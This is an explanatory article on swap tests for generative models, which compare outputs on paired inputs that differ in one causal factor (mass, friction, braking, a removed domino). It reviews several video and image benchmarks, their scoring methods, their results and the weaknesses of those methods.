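# Swapping roles, masses and causes to test whether generative models track causal structure

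## What a swap test measures, with a two-ball example

Generative models learn from examples to produce text, images, video or plans. Many researchers hope that the strongest of them contain a world model, meaning whatever inside a system lets it predict how its environment changes, including under different actions. A convincing output is weak evidence of a world model. A system could produce a video of one ball knocking another across a table by computing, in some way, the effect of mass and speed, or by imitating thousands of training clips in which a struck ball rolls away.

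A swap test is a way to tell these apart. The tester prepares two inputs that differ in only one causal factor, such as who pushes whom, which ball is heavier or which action a robot takes. The model produces an output for each, and the tester checks whether the outputs differ as the real outcomes would. Sensitivity and invariance both matter. Sensitivity means that the output changes in the right direction when a cause of the outcome changes. Invariance means that the output stays the same under a nuisance change, which is a change irrelevant to the outcome, such as a new colour or camera angle.

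A single video can't show whether an outcome depends on mass, because that requires comparing at least two outcomes, one for each mass. More videos of ordinary scenes don't help much either, because the familiar pattern and the causal rule agree in most of them. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark for video models on this reasoning. The two videos must do more than differ, since the benchmark requires the effects of a change to spread to the motion that depends on it and the remaining motion to stay as it was.

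### The collision as a causal model

A structural causal model is a precise description of what depends on what. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) defines it as a graph and a set of equations. Each variable V gets its value from an equation, or mechanism, of the form V = f(parents, U). The parents are the variables that directly cause V, and U is noise, meaning background circumstances that the model does not explain.

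Take a ball of mass m1 that moves at speed v and hits a resting ball of mass m2 head-on. The collision is elastic, so no kinetic energy goes into heat or sound, and for the moment there is no noise. Momentum before and after must agree, which gives m1·v = m1·v1′ + m2·v2′. In an elastic collision the balls also separate as fast as they approached, so v2′ − v1′ = v. Solving the pair of equations gives the two mechanisms:

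v1′ = v(m1 − m2)/(m1 + m2)

v2′ = 2·m1·v/(m1 + m2)

A negative value means the ball moves back the way the striking ball came. Nave, in *Head-on Elastic Collisions*, mentions the extreme case, in which a ball thrown at the ground bounces back and the Earth hardly moves.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms as they are. Setting m1 to 1, for example, is usually written do(m1 = 1). The effect spreads only to the variable's descendants, which are the variables downstream of it in the graph (*Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, 2022). Sensitivity and invariance both depend on this. Both final speeds are downstream of the masses, so they may change when a mass does, but colour appears in neither equation, so changing a ball's colour must not change them.

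The direction of the causal arrows also matters. From final speeds of 1 and 3, an observer can work out that the striking ball was three times as heavy as its target. But catching the target just after impact, which sets its speed to 0, changes neither mass. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses this asymmetry as a training signal for image models. The method penalises any shift in the predicted cause after an intervention on an effect, whereas an intervention on the cause should change the effect.

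With v = 2, the equations give these results:

| Change to the scene | m1 | m2 | Striking ball leaves at | Struck ball leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Masses swapped | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Colours swapped | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Both masses doubled | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The mass swap is an asymmetry test, a swap test in which exchanging two items should change the result. The change is clearest in the striking ball, which rolls on when it is the heavier ball and bounces back when it is the lighter one. The struck ball moves forward in both cases, so a tester who recorded only its direction might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored mass. The speed of separation is 2 in every row, so the mass swap should leave it unchanged.

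Doubling both masses is a useful test because it changes two causes of the outcome without changing the outcome. The masses enter the equations only as a ratio, which doubling both preserves. A model using the crude rule that heavier means faster would pass the ordinary swap but fail this test. A tester therefore can't permanently sort variables into causes and nuisances, and has to work out the expected answer from the mechanism for each change.

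A still picture of two balls of equal size doesn't show which one is heavier, so Li and colleagues can intervene on mass without changing the first frame of the video. Only the text prompt then specifies the difference. A failure could therefore mean that the model has no working rule for mass, or that it has one but doesn't connect the prompt to it.

### Two imagined models and four cells

Two hypothetical models produce a perfect video of the original scene. The replaying model always shows the striking ball moving at speed 1 and the struck ball flying off at speed 3, whatever the prompt specifies. The jumpy model responds correctly to the mass swap but also reacts to every other change, so swapping the colours sends the striking ball backwards.

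Each comparison between two inputs falls into one of four cells:

| | The output changed | The output did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **It should change** | Sensitivity, if the change is the right one | Missed cause |
| **It should not change** | Spurious reaction | Invariance |

The replaying model's output is classed as "missed cause" on the mass swap and "invariance" on the colour swap. The jumpy model gets the mass swap right, but its output on the colour swap is classed as "spurious reaction". The jumpy model would get a perfect score on a test made only of mass swaps, and so would the replaying model on a test made only of colour swaps.

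Averages also hide this, because each model gets two of the three videos right across the original scene, the mass swap and the colour swap. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) uses a stricter scoring rule for language tasks. It groups near-identical cases and credits a model only if it gets every case in the group right. Both models score zero under this rule, since each gets one video wrong.

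Jumpiness occurs in real models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, reports a study in which trivial variations, such as new option labels or reordered definitions, could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. Someone who ran only the "should change" half of a swap test on such a model could mistake this instability for responsiveness.

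A model can land in the top left cell and still have the physics wrong, for example if it answers the mass swap by making both balls faster. The tester must therefore check the direction of the change and preferably its size. The tester must also measure how much outputs vary between runs on the same prompt, because most generative models start from a random draw and their outputs will differ somewhat by chance. Without that baseline, a difference between two outputs is little evidence that the swap had an effect.

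One check needs no answer key. In *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers a question, answers it again under a changed premise, and answers once more after a further change restores the original premise. The first and last answers should agree. In the collision, swapping the masses twice should bring back speeds of 1 and 3. This seems to be a weaker test of the middle answer than Lin and colleagues claim. They hold that the last step tests it implicitly by building on it, but the replaying model ignores both swaps and returns 1 and 3 every time. The check therefore catches some models whose answers change erratically but misses the replaying model.

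A system that had memorised the four rows of the collision table would also pass all four. Swap tests compare how an output depends on an input with how an outcome depends on its cause, but only at the values tested.

### Counterfactuals and the hidden background

An intervention concerns what happens if somebody changes a thing, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different and the background circumstances had stayed the same. The two differ when the collision is noisy. Let e be the bounciness of the contact, where 1 is the elastic case and 0 means the balls stick together. The mechanisms become v1′ = v(m1 − e·m2)/(m1 + m2) and v2′ = (1 + e)·m1·v/(m1 + m2). Suppose e is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, and nobody can see which.

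If somebody swaps the masses before the next collision, so that a ball of mass 1 hits a ball of mass 3, the best prediction is that the balls will leave either at −1 and 1 or at −0.25 and 0.75. Now suppose a collision with the original masses has already happened, and the balls left at 1.25 and 2.25. Only e = 0.5 gives those speeds, so we can be certain that if the masses had been swapped in that collision, the balls would have left at −0.25 and 0.75.

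*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) divides that reasoning into three steps: abduction (infer the hidden circumstances from what happened), action (change one mechanism) and prediction (run the altered model with the inferred circumstances held fixed). The paper derives from this a "same-world constraint" on generated pairs. Suppose a video model shows the original collision ending with velocities of 1.25 and 2.25, and the swapped one with −1 and 1. The pair violates the constraint because the bounciness has changed from 0.5 to 1, so the difference between the videos no longer isolates the effect of mass. A judge who scored the videos one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each is physically possible.

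The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these kinds of question in three levels. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, names them association, intervention and counterfactuals, with seeing, doing and imagining as the matching activities:

- Association, P(y | x), covers what one observation tells about another, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease.
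- Intervention, P(y | do(x)), covers what happens if somebody acts. Will the headache go if I take aspirin?
- Counterfactuals, P(y_x | x′, y′), concern the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually occurred. Was it the aspirin that stopped the headache?

Answers at a higher level settle questions at the lower ones, but not the reverse. Suppose the heavier ball is red in every training clip. A red striking ball then predicts a fast target, and a model that relies on redness fits the clips exactly as well as one that relies on mass. Painting the lighter ball red distinguishes the two models, so a colour swap is worth running even though its physics is trivial.

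Pearl concluded that systems which only fit observed data remain at the level of association however much data they get. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data from one level almost always leave answers at the higher levels undetermined. How far this limit applies to a particular model depends on its training. The Shanghai team points out that recordings with labelled actions help to separate P(y | x) from P(y | do(x)), and some models train on such recordings.

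Most swap tests probe the level of intervention. Counterfactual tests are harder to build because the answer can't be observed in the real world. For example, nobody can re-run a drug trial on the same patients without the drug. A simulator avoids this problem because its operator can hold e at 0.5 and run the collision again.

### Earlier uses of matched pairs

Psychologists who study infants faced the same problem decades earlier, because their subjects could not explain their answers. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace the method to a 1985 experiment in which 5.5-month-olds watched a screen swing like a drawbridge with a box in its path. They looked longer when the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there, than when it stopped at 120. When the box was out of the way, the difference disappeared. Experiments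 on collisions soon followed. Leslie and Keeble (1987), in an experiment that Baillargeon describes, compared a brick that set another moving on contact with the same two motions separated by half a second.

A 1994 experiment by Kotovsky and Baillargeon closely resembles the two-ball test. Eleven-month-olds first handled a small, a medium and a large cylinder, and so learned their weights. They then watched the medium cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track. Next, either the small or the large cylinder sent the bug to the end of the track, and the infants looked longer when it was the small one. Other infants, who had first seen the medium cylinder send the bug to the end, looked equally long whether the small or the large cylinder did so next, since any of the three might then have done it. This control rules out a simple preference for looking at small cylinders.

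The minimal pair comes from linguistics. It consists of two sentences that differ in a single respect, only one of which is acceptable. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs for testing language models, including "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Length and vocabulary also affect a sentence's probability, so both sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Some of the automatically generated sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the oddness doesn't favor either one.

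Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, applied the infant method to video prediction with the same kind of matching. They spliced their impossible videos from the frames of possible ones, so every frame and every pair of neighbouring frames occurs in both kinds. If a model's prediction error is higher on the impossible videos, only the longer order of events can explain the difference.

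## Pairs of generated videos whose prompts differ in one physical detail

Piloto and colleagues made both videos in each pair themselves and measured how well a model predicted them. A model that generates video needs a different test because the tester controls only the inputs. Many of these models take a still image as the first frame and a text prompt describing what happens next. The tester can keep the image fixed, write two prompts that differ in one physical detail, and compare the resulting videos.

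*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds 319 such pairs from real footage of driving and robot arms. In one pair, the image shows a grey van driving level with the car carrying the camera. One prompt has the camera car accelerate aggressively and the other has it brake hard. Neither prompt mentions which vehicle ends up in front, because a model given the outcome could draw it without predicting what braking does.

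The image comes from just before the action starts, since a later frame would already show the effect of one of the two actions. A still image can't show speed, so both prompts also describe how the camera moves and how fast the vehicles travel.

An expert on driving and an expert on robot arms chose the physical variables after looking through 1,000 clips. They settled on 18 kinds of test under six headings:

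- Surface friction, such as a dry or an icy road.
- Material and medium, such as a gripper closing on a wooden block or a sponge.
- Obstacles, such as a clear road or one with a traffic cone.
- Position, such as a gripper that closes on an object or beside it.
- Force, such as gentle or hard braking.
- Timing, such as a gripper that closes before or after it reaches the object.

Object mass is one of the 18 kinds. It sits, rather oddly, under obstacles and has only 15 pairs.

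Three researchers had to agree on every pair of prompts. They rejected about 37% of the first drafts, mostly because a prompt didn't fit the image or was too vague. In the environment tests, a photo of a sunny road contradicts a prompt about ice, so Cai and colleagues used an image editor to add things like snow or a cone to some frames. But no single frame can show a road that is both dry and frozen. In such a pair, either the frame favours one of the prompts or the two videos start from different frames, so the prompt isn't the only difference.

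### How a pair gets its score

The score, APEO, has four parts, and a pair passes or fails each one. Three of them also have a version for single videos.

| | Check on one video | Check on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | The prompted action happens, to the right object | The two actions differ visibly, in the direction the prompts ask for |
| Physics | Nothing teleports, melts or moves without a force | The motion matches before the action and then diverges as physics predicts |
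| Environment | Background and camera stay stable | Both videos have nearly the same background |
| Outcome | None | The results differ in the predicted direction |

In terms of the two-ball example, the outcome check measures sensitivity and the environment check measures invariance. The main score averages the four paired pass rates, so a pair that fails some checks still earns partial credit. The replaying model, which returns the same video whatever the prompt, would score 25% because it would always pass the environment check and fail the other three. It would score zero under a strict rule that credits only pairs with no failures.

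Nine models together produced 2,871 pairs, too many for people to score by hand, so Cai and colleagues used a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge. It receives both videos and both prompts and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car in the second video stops in a shorter distance.

On 421 samples that people had also labelled, the judge agreed with them on 82.3% of decisions, and people agreed with each other on 84.0%. Raw agreement overstates how good any judge is when one answer is much more common than the other. About 75% of all outcomes failed, so someone who marked every outcome as a failure without watching would match the judge about 75% of the time. The 82.3% is also an average over the parts of the score, so it doesn't show how well the judge detects small effects, such as a slightly longer skid.

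### What the nine models did

The best model, xAI's Grok Imagine, scored 51.7%, just ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 at 50.9%. The four open models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 27.8%, barely above what the replaying model would get. On the outcome check alone, which is a clearer measure, Grok Imagine passed 45.1% of pairs and the open models averaged 13.5%.

The results depend heavily on the variable. These are the outcome pass rates over all nine models:

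| Variable | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| Force | 40.4% |
| Position | 30.9% |
| Material and medium | 23.9% |
| Obstacles (including mass) | 15.5% |
| Timing | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | 14.2% |
| Object mass alone | 7.4% |

Cai and colleagues suggest that scores are higher when the physical difference is easier to see. Pressing the accelerator harder has a dramatic effect that is common in driving footage, whereas a light object and a heavy one can look identical in the first frame. Difficulty of simulation seems a poor explanation, since friction is arguably no harder to simulate than force. Visibility explains the timing results less well, though. Viewers can easily see whether a gripper closes before or after it reaches a marker pen, and whether it picks up the pen, yet in one example the arm picked it up either way.

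Results are uneven even within one model. Grok Imagine got the outcome right in 78% of the pairs that contrasted gentle with hard braking, but it failed all 18 pairs that contrasted braking with a steady speed, even though that contrast ought to be easier.

Chance also affects the results, because each model made only one video per prompt. Repeats are slow when an open model needs 20 to 40 minutes to make one video, whereas testers of language models can quickly rerun or reword a question. Two videos that differ at random will sometimes differ in the right direction, and the number of reversed outcomes gives a rough idea of how often this happens. About 25% of all pairs had the right outcome, while in about 7% the result went the wrong way, as when a car that brakes gets closer to the car in front. If random differences go either way equally often, around 7 of those 25 percentage points could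 be due to chance.

### How much of the bottleneck is arithmetic

Every model did worse on the paired checks for adherence and physics than on the single-video versions. Cai and colleagues call this the contrastive bottleneck, meaning a model can make two convincing videos that don't differ as they should. Their main example is HunyuanVideo-1.5, an open model that passed the physics check on 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs.

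Some of that drop would appear in any model, because a pair needs two good videos. If each video passes 64.4% of the time, independently of the other, both pass 0.644 × 0.644, or about 41%, of the time. The same sum for all nine models gives:

| Model | Physics, single video | Two independent passes | Physics, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 70.5% | 50% | 42.6% |
| Veo 3.1 | 69.7% | 49% | 40.1% |
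| Seedance 2.0 | 74.0% | 55% | 28.8% |
| Kling 3.0 | 65.5% | 43% | 23.8% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 58.6% | 34% | 20.7% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.2% | 30% | 18.8% |
| Wan2.2 | 52.0% | 27% | 14.1% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 64.4% | 41% | 12.2% |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 42.5% | 18% | 10.7% |

HunyuanVideo-1.5's pass rate on pairs is 29 points below what it would be if the two videos passed independently, so needing two good videos explains less than half of its drop from single videos to pairs. For Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1, the shortfall is only 7 to 9 points, and needing two good videos explains most of the drop. On adherence, all nine models did better on pairs than independence predicts. Grok Imagine passed on 69.2% of single videos, which predicts 48% of pairs, and it passed on 49.2%.

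The 41% figure is only a rough benchmark because it assumes that the two videos in a pair pass or fail independently. Videos of the same scene may tend to pass or fail together, which would raise the expected rate. The single-video and paired physics checks also measure different things. The single-video check tests for faults such as melting objects, so two flawless copies of one video would pass it but fail as a pair. A pair can also pass when at least one of its videos fails the single-video check. In tests where the car had to move sideways, Seedance 2.0 passed the physics check on 50.0% of single videos and 70.6% of pairs, which would be impossible if a paired pass required two single passes.

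The models' failure to respond to the changed detail does seem real. The judge attributed 90% of the paired physics failures to the two videos following the same path.

But such failures are rare when both videos pass every single-video check. Both passed in 314 of the 2,871 cases, and only 8.3% of those, about 26, had the wrong outcome, out of 2,159 wrong outcomes in total. Nearly all the other wrong outcomes came with a visible fault in at least one video. Some of those faults, such as an unstable background, had nothing to do with the swap, so the paired check still adds information. But a tester who scored videos one at a time, and checked each against its prompt, would already have noticed something wrong with most of these pairs.

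### Missing physics or ignored text

As with the two balls, a failed mass swap could come from missing physics or from ignored text. The friction tests help distinguish these because ice and snow are visible. Averaged over the nine models, the road-friction pairs showed the difference described in the prompts 64% of the time, but the outcome was right only 15% of the time. In one example, a model generated a dry road and a snowy one, and the car took the same distance to stop on both. The information about the surface, whether from the prompt or from an edited frame, changed the look of the road but not the car's motion, which points to missing physics.

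Mass offers no such check, because its effect on the motion is the only visible sign that the model has registered it. Li and colleagues' mass changes have the same problem. The data are also sparse. The 7.4% for object mass is 10 correct outcomes in 135 attempts, and eight of the ten came from Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1.

*PhyCoVE* (2026) gives a model a video of the original event and an instruction to change something in it, such as making a yellow duck 5.5 times as heavy from the first frame onwards. The instruction doesn't state the result. Unlike a still image, the video shows how the duck moved at its original weight, but the model could still disregard the instruction.

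Cai and colleagues also added descriptions of the outcome to Grok Imagine's prompts, for instance that the gap to the car in front increases. Correct outcomes rose only from 45.1% to 52.0%, whereas the hints should have nearly solved the problem if it were mainly one of working out the consequences. The comparison is slightly inexact because the runs with hints covered 17 categories and the baseline covered the full benchmark. Cai and colleagues conclude that the model often can't render the right change in motion even when the prompt describes it. That seems right, but a model that gives little weight to such wording would produce the same result. The test also pooled all the variables, so it can't settle the question for mass.

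### Checking the cause as well as the effect

In *VACT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) check whether the cause appears in the video before they score the effect. In their opening example, OpenAI's video model Sora produced a splash both when asked for a stone thrown into a swimming pool and when asked for a feather.

Their system builds its tests from short descriptions, such as "a hand squeezes a sponge". A language model lists causes and outcomes that a viewer could answer yes or no about, draws a causal graph, and writes a rule for each outcome. For the sponge, water comes out if the sponge is wet and the hand fully compresses it. Another language model writes prompts for different combinations of causes, and the video model receives only these prompts, with no first frame. A vision-language model then checks which causes and outcomes appear in each video. It answers the questions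 about outcomes first, so that it is less likely to infer a splash from having identified a stone.

Yang and colleagues made 60 sets of rules this way, covering 20 situations. Five students who didn't know the source rated them 3.73 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.65 for rules people wrote. But some of the rules are crude. Under one rule, a hammer cracks a block of ice if and only if the hammer's head is metal, so a video of a heavy wooden mallet cracking the ice would count as an error.

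The scores cover three levels of causal ability:

- Text consistency is the share of prompted details that appear in the video. The ten models got 58% to 64% of the causes right, where guessing would give 50%.
- Generation consistency concerns whether the same causes keep producing the same outcome. They mostly did, with deviations in roughly 12% of cases.
- Rule consistency is the share of outcomes that follow the real rule.

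The third level has two versions. One bases the correct outcome on the causes in the prompt, and the models scored 53% to 59% on it. The other uses the causes that actually appear in the video, so if the prompt asked for a feather but the video shows a stone, a splash counts as correct. The models scored 70% to 76% on this version. Much of the failure therefore came from videos that didn't show the requested causes, but a substantial share remained even when the scoring allowed for that.

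Yang and colleagues suspect that the models often produce a fixed outcome whatever the causes, as with the splash. This can't be the whole explanation, because both versions give equal weight to cases where the outcome should happen and cases where it shouldn't. A model that always produced the same outcome would therefore score 50% on each. A score above 70% means that outcomes vary with the causes on screen.

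That is still only association, in Pearl's terms. In the second version the video model determines which causes appear, and stones may appear with splashes simply because they do in the training clips. Only the first version tests an intervention, and the models did barely better than guessing on it. Even when the prompt stated both the causes and the outcomes, the videos matched only 55% to 63% of the details.

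These figures describe an older generation of models. What-If World tested one of the ten, CogVideoX1.5, a year later, and it came last. The method also needs causes that a viewer can identify, a limit that newer models won't remove. It can vary density by swapping a stone for a feather, but then the appearance changes too, and a model could get the splash right by associating it with the look of stones. The method therefore can't test a pure mass swap between two balls that look identical.

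### Drawing worlds with different laws

All these swaps change a condition, such as the force of braking, but not the laws of physics. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) changes the laws themselves. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food whenever the farmer arrives, until he kills it for Thanksgiving. The paper's benchmark, CF-World, tests models that generate still images on 1,092 scenarios with three prompts each.

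In a scenario about gravity, the first prompt might describe an apple falling from a tree. The second would state that gravity pulls sideways and that the apple flies off to the left. The third would state only that gravity pulls sideways, so the model has to infer where the apple goes. The scenarios draw on school-level physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology. A language model wrote the candidates, and five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 of them and kept about a third.

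Two vision-language judges scored the images from 0 to 1, mainly on whether they showed the expected feature. If a model scored below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario, its altered versions counted as zero. This stops a model from getting credit for a strange picture when it can't draw the normal one. These are the scores of five of the 14 models, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge:

| Model | Ordinary law | Altered law, result stated | Altered law, result left out |
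|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

All 14 models did worse under altered laws. BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons before it draws, did better than BAGEL at every level. Random variation explains little of the difference. When Lei and colleagues tested the ten open models with five random seeds, scores in the hardest condition had a standard deviation of at most 0.015.

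The middle column is relevant to the hint test with Grok Imagine. Prompts in that column state the result, so the model has nothing to deduce, yet the scores of all ten open models fell more at this step than at the next. The contrast is exaggerated because a score of 0.3 has less room to fall. Even so, much of the drop occurs before any causal reasoning is needed.

Lei and colleagues argue that the models can't separate laws from the familiar scenes in which they learned them. A further test with simple symbols, using 198 prompts that covered 33 rules, suggests a more general weakness. The ten open models averaged 0.38 under ordinary rules and 0.33 under altered ones. Three models, including FLUX.2-dev, did almost as well under the altered rules. The models were already poor at applying ordinary rules, so the strangeness of the altered rules doesn't explain most of the failure in this test.

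Familiar associations have some effect. The same models scored at least 0.92 when asked to draw two things that often appear together, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for things that rarely do. Replacing an object's name with a description also raised all ten models' scores on the altered-law prompts that stated the result, but by no more than 0.09.

A low score on CF-World doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the real law. A model could have a good working rule for gravity and still be unable to replace it on request, and a thoroughly learned rule might even be harder to override. CF-World tests whether a model can treat a law as something that could be different, which is more than an ordinary swap test requires.

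Judging strange pictures is also harder than judging normal ones. Lei and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Two people reached 0.85 with each other. The judges reached 0.71 and 0.76 overall against the average of those two people, but only 0.58 to 0.70 on the altered worlds. In early trials, one of the judges, Qwen3-VL, sometimes gave high marks to pictures in which everything looked normal, a weakness it shared with the models it was scoring. Lei and colleagues therefore told it to look for flaws whenever the law was altered. This reduces the problem but may cause the judge to mark down correct pictures.

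## Generated videos compared with a simulator's answer

A physics simulator computes what should happen in a scene, whereas a vision-language judge has to infer it and can get it wrong. The tester simulates a scene, changes one thing, simulates it again, and compares the generative model's two videos with the simulator's two correct ones.

A simulator can change one factor and hold everything else fixed, which is hard to do with real footage. *PhyCoVE* points out that changing only the mass of a real ping-pong ball would take a second ball that looks identical but is exactly, say, ten times as heavy. Because the correct answer is a whole video rather than a yes or no, the tester can also measure how much of the change a model reproduced. However, simulated scenes tend to be simple, and a score may depend on how closely a model matches one particular simulation run.

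### An early version with towers and balls

*CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) used this design for falling towers, bouncing balls and collisions. Each test has four parts: an opening image (A), what happens next (B), a second opening image in which an object has moved or disappeared (C), and what happens after that change (D). A model sees A, B and C and has to predict D. Every object has a mass of 1 or 10 and one of two friction values. Mass and friction aren't visible, but they stay the same in both runs, so the model has to infer them from the first run. The noisy two-ball collision required the same inference.

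The benchmark has about 300,000 simulated experiments. Baradel and colleagues made sure each setup had at least two combinations of hidden values with clearly different outcomes, so a model that ignored B couldn't do well.

The models in this test predicted the positions of objects and didn't generate video. Baradel and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that assumes everything moves as it did in the original run. In the collision scenes, this rule had an error of 0.665. An existing network that predicted the motion from the changed image alone did slightly worse, at 0.701. Their own network, which also used the original run, had an error of 0.173.

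The copying rule does well because a small change to a scene leaves much of the motion unchanged. A video can therefore look very similar to the correct answer without reflecting the change. *PhyCoVE* also found that the unedited videos overlapped with the correct ones more than the edited videos from any of the seven current video models did.

People find the task hard. Baradel and colleagues asked 100 people to click where the blocks of a tower would end up. Their average error was 59 pixels when they saw only the changed tower and 55 when they had also watched the original one, compared with 28 for the network. Assuming that no block moves gives an error of only 33 pixels, partly because about half of the towers stay standing.

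### Chains of events in CausalCascade

CausalCascade, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses a simulator to test models that generate video from a first frame and a prompt. Its 50 scenes, made in the 3D program Blender, show chains of events. In one, a seesaw tips, and a blue ball rolls down it and knocks over a row of dominoes. Other scenes use Galton boards, in which a ball bounces down through rows of pegs.

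Each scene has an event graph, with an arrow from every event to the events it directly causes. The 50 graphs contain 267 events and 226 arrows. Li and colleagues used the graphs to write questions about the videos, such as whether one event led directly to another, and a vision-language model judged the answers. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89 of 100 questions.

The prompts come at three levels. The first gives only the state of the scene, including masses and friction. The second adds the event that starts the chain, and the third describes the whole chain and how it ends.

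Another set of measures, which Li and colleagues adapted from the Physics-IQ benchmark, needs no judge. Software marks the pixels where something moves, then divides the area that moves in both the generated and the simulated video by the area that moves in either, so 1 is a perfect match. With first-level prompts, the nine models averaged 0.194 when the timing of the motion didn't matter and 0.043 when the motion had to be in the right place at the right moment.

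The timed measure is strict because a ball that follows exactly the right path but lags by one ball's width scores zero at every moment. Lateness explains only part of the gap. When Li and colleagues let software shift and stretch the timing, within limits, to find a better match, the average rose only to 0.063. Short videos don't explain much either. Four of the models made videos of about five seconds, while the simulated runs last nearly eight seconds on average, but the other five models still averaged only 0.050.

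Describing the whole chain in the prompt helped more with the events than with the motion. The average score on the questions rose from 0.193 to 0.325, while timed overlap rose only from 0.043 to 0.067.

A low overlap doesn't always mean the physics is wrong. On a Galton board, a tiny difference in how the ball hits the first peg can send it down a different path, so a generated video could be consistent with the laws of mechanics and still differ from the one run that Li and colleagues simulated.

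### Effect and Preserve, with one domino removed

To make the counterfactual versions, Li and colleagues changed one object at a time and reran the simulation. Of the 2,832 variants they kept, 326 delete the object, 747 move it, 290 rescale it and 1,469 change its mass. The mass changes make an object about 1.6 to 100 times heavier or lighter.

The counterfactual evaluation uses 225 pairs, each with an original scene and one variant. There are 50 pairs for each of the three visible changes and 75 for mass. Li and colleagues chose pairs in which the change had a clear effect in the simulator, without looking at any model's videos. Both prompts in a pair are at the first level, and the model starts from the same random seed for both.

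The scoring divides the moving areas of a pair into three groups:

- Preserved motion (P) appears in both videos.
- Suppressed motion (S) appears only in the original.
- Induced motion (I) appears only in the variant.

The software does this once for the simulated pair and once for the generated pair, whose areas are P′, S′ and I′. With ∩ for the area that two regions share, ∪ for the area they cover together and bars for size, the two scores are:

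Effect = (|S ∩ S′| + |I ∩ I′|) / (|S ∪ S′| + |I ∪ I′|)

Preserve = |P ∩ P′| / |P ∪ P′|

Effect is a measure of sensitivity, and Preserve is meant as a measure of invariance.

Imagine a row of six dominoes, each of which moves only within its own patch of the picture, with all patches the same size. In the original run, all six fall. Then somebody removes the fourth domino. The first three still fall, but the gap is too wide for the third to reach the fifth, so the last two stay standing. In the simulated pair, patches 1 to 3 are therefore preserved, patches 4 to 6 are suppressed and nothing is induced. Five imaginary models would score as follows:

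| What the model generates | Moving patches, original | Moving patches, domino 4 removed | Effect | Preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct outcomes | 1–6 | 1–3 | 1 | 1 |
| A chain that jumps the gap | 1–6 | 1–3, 5–6 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| The same video twice, with domino 4 redrawn | 1–6 | 1–6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A chain that always stops after domino 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| The correct outcomes, but six patches of background drift in the second video | 1–6 | 1–3, background | 1/3 | 1 |

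The model whose dominoes keep falling past the gap gets a third of the Effect score without any causal response, only because the first frame has no domino in the fourth patch and so nothing moves there. The model with the drifting background gets the same Effect score, although its dominoes move exactly as they should.

Like the model that repeats itself, the model whose chain always stops early scores zero on Effect. But its chain never reaches the gap, so its videos give no evidence either way about the gap. It even scores higher than the gap-jumping model on Preserve. Neither score measures timing, so a model whose first three dominoes all fell at once could still score 1 on both.

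The real scores were very low. Effect ranged from 0.011 to 0.055 across all models and kinds of change. The best Preserve scores, about 0.25 to 0.30, all came from Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, an open model from Alibaba. In one of its failures, which resembles the second row of the table, moving a single domino should have stopped the chain before it reached a fork, but the dominoes in the generated video kept falling along both branches.

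Mass changes had an average Effect of 0.028, compared with 0.033 to 0.036 for the visible changes. All of these are so close to zero that the difference is only weak evidence that mass is harder. The models may also have failed to use the new mass, which appears only in the prompt.

Preserve seems to be a poor measure of invariance, because it depends heavily on whether a model puts motion in the right place. A model could leave the unaffected motion unchanged and still score badly if that motion was wrong in both videos. Consistent with this, the nine models rank in the same order for deletions on Preserve as on plain spatial overlap in single videos, except that two adjacent models are swapped.

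### Where the chains first break

Li and colleagues also examined 90 videos of unaltered scenes, ten from each model, and noted where each first departed from the simulated run:

| First failure | Videos |
|---|---|
| The scene loses consistency, for example when a ball splits into several | 33 |
| A triggering or intermediate event is missing or wrong | 43 |
| One event doesn't lead to the next as it should | 8 |
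| Events happen in the wrong order | 4 |
| The outcome is wrong or doesn't last | 2 |

The failures in the first two rows account for 84.4% of the videos. Li and colleagues call them foundational because a chain of causes can't run properly without stable objects and the events that start it.

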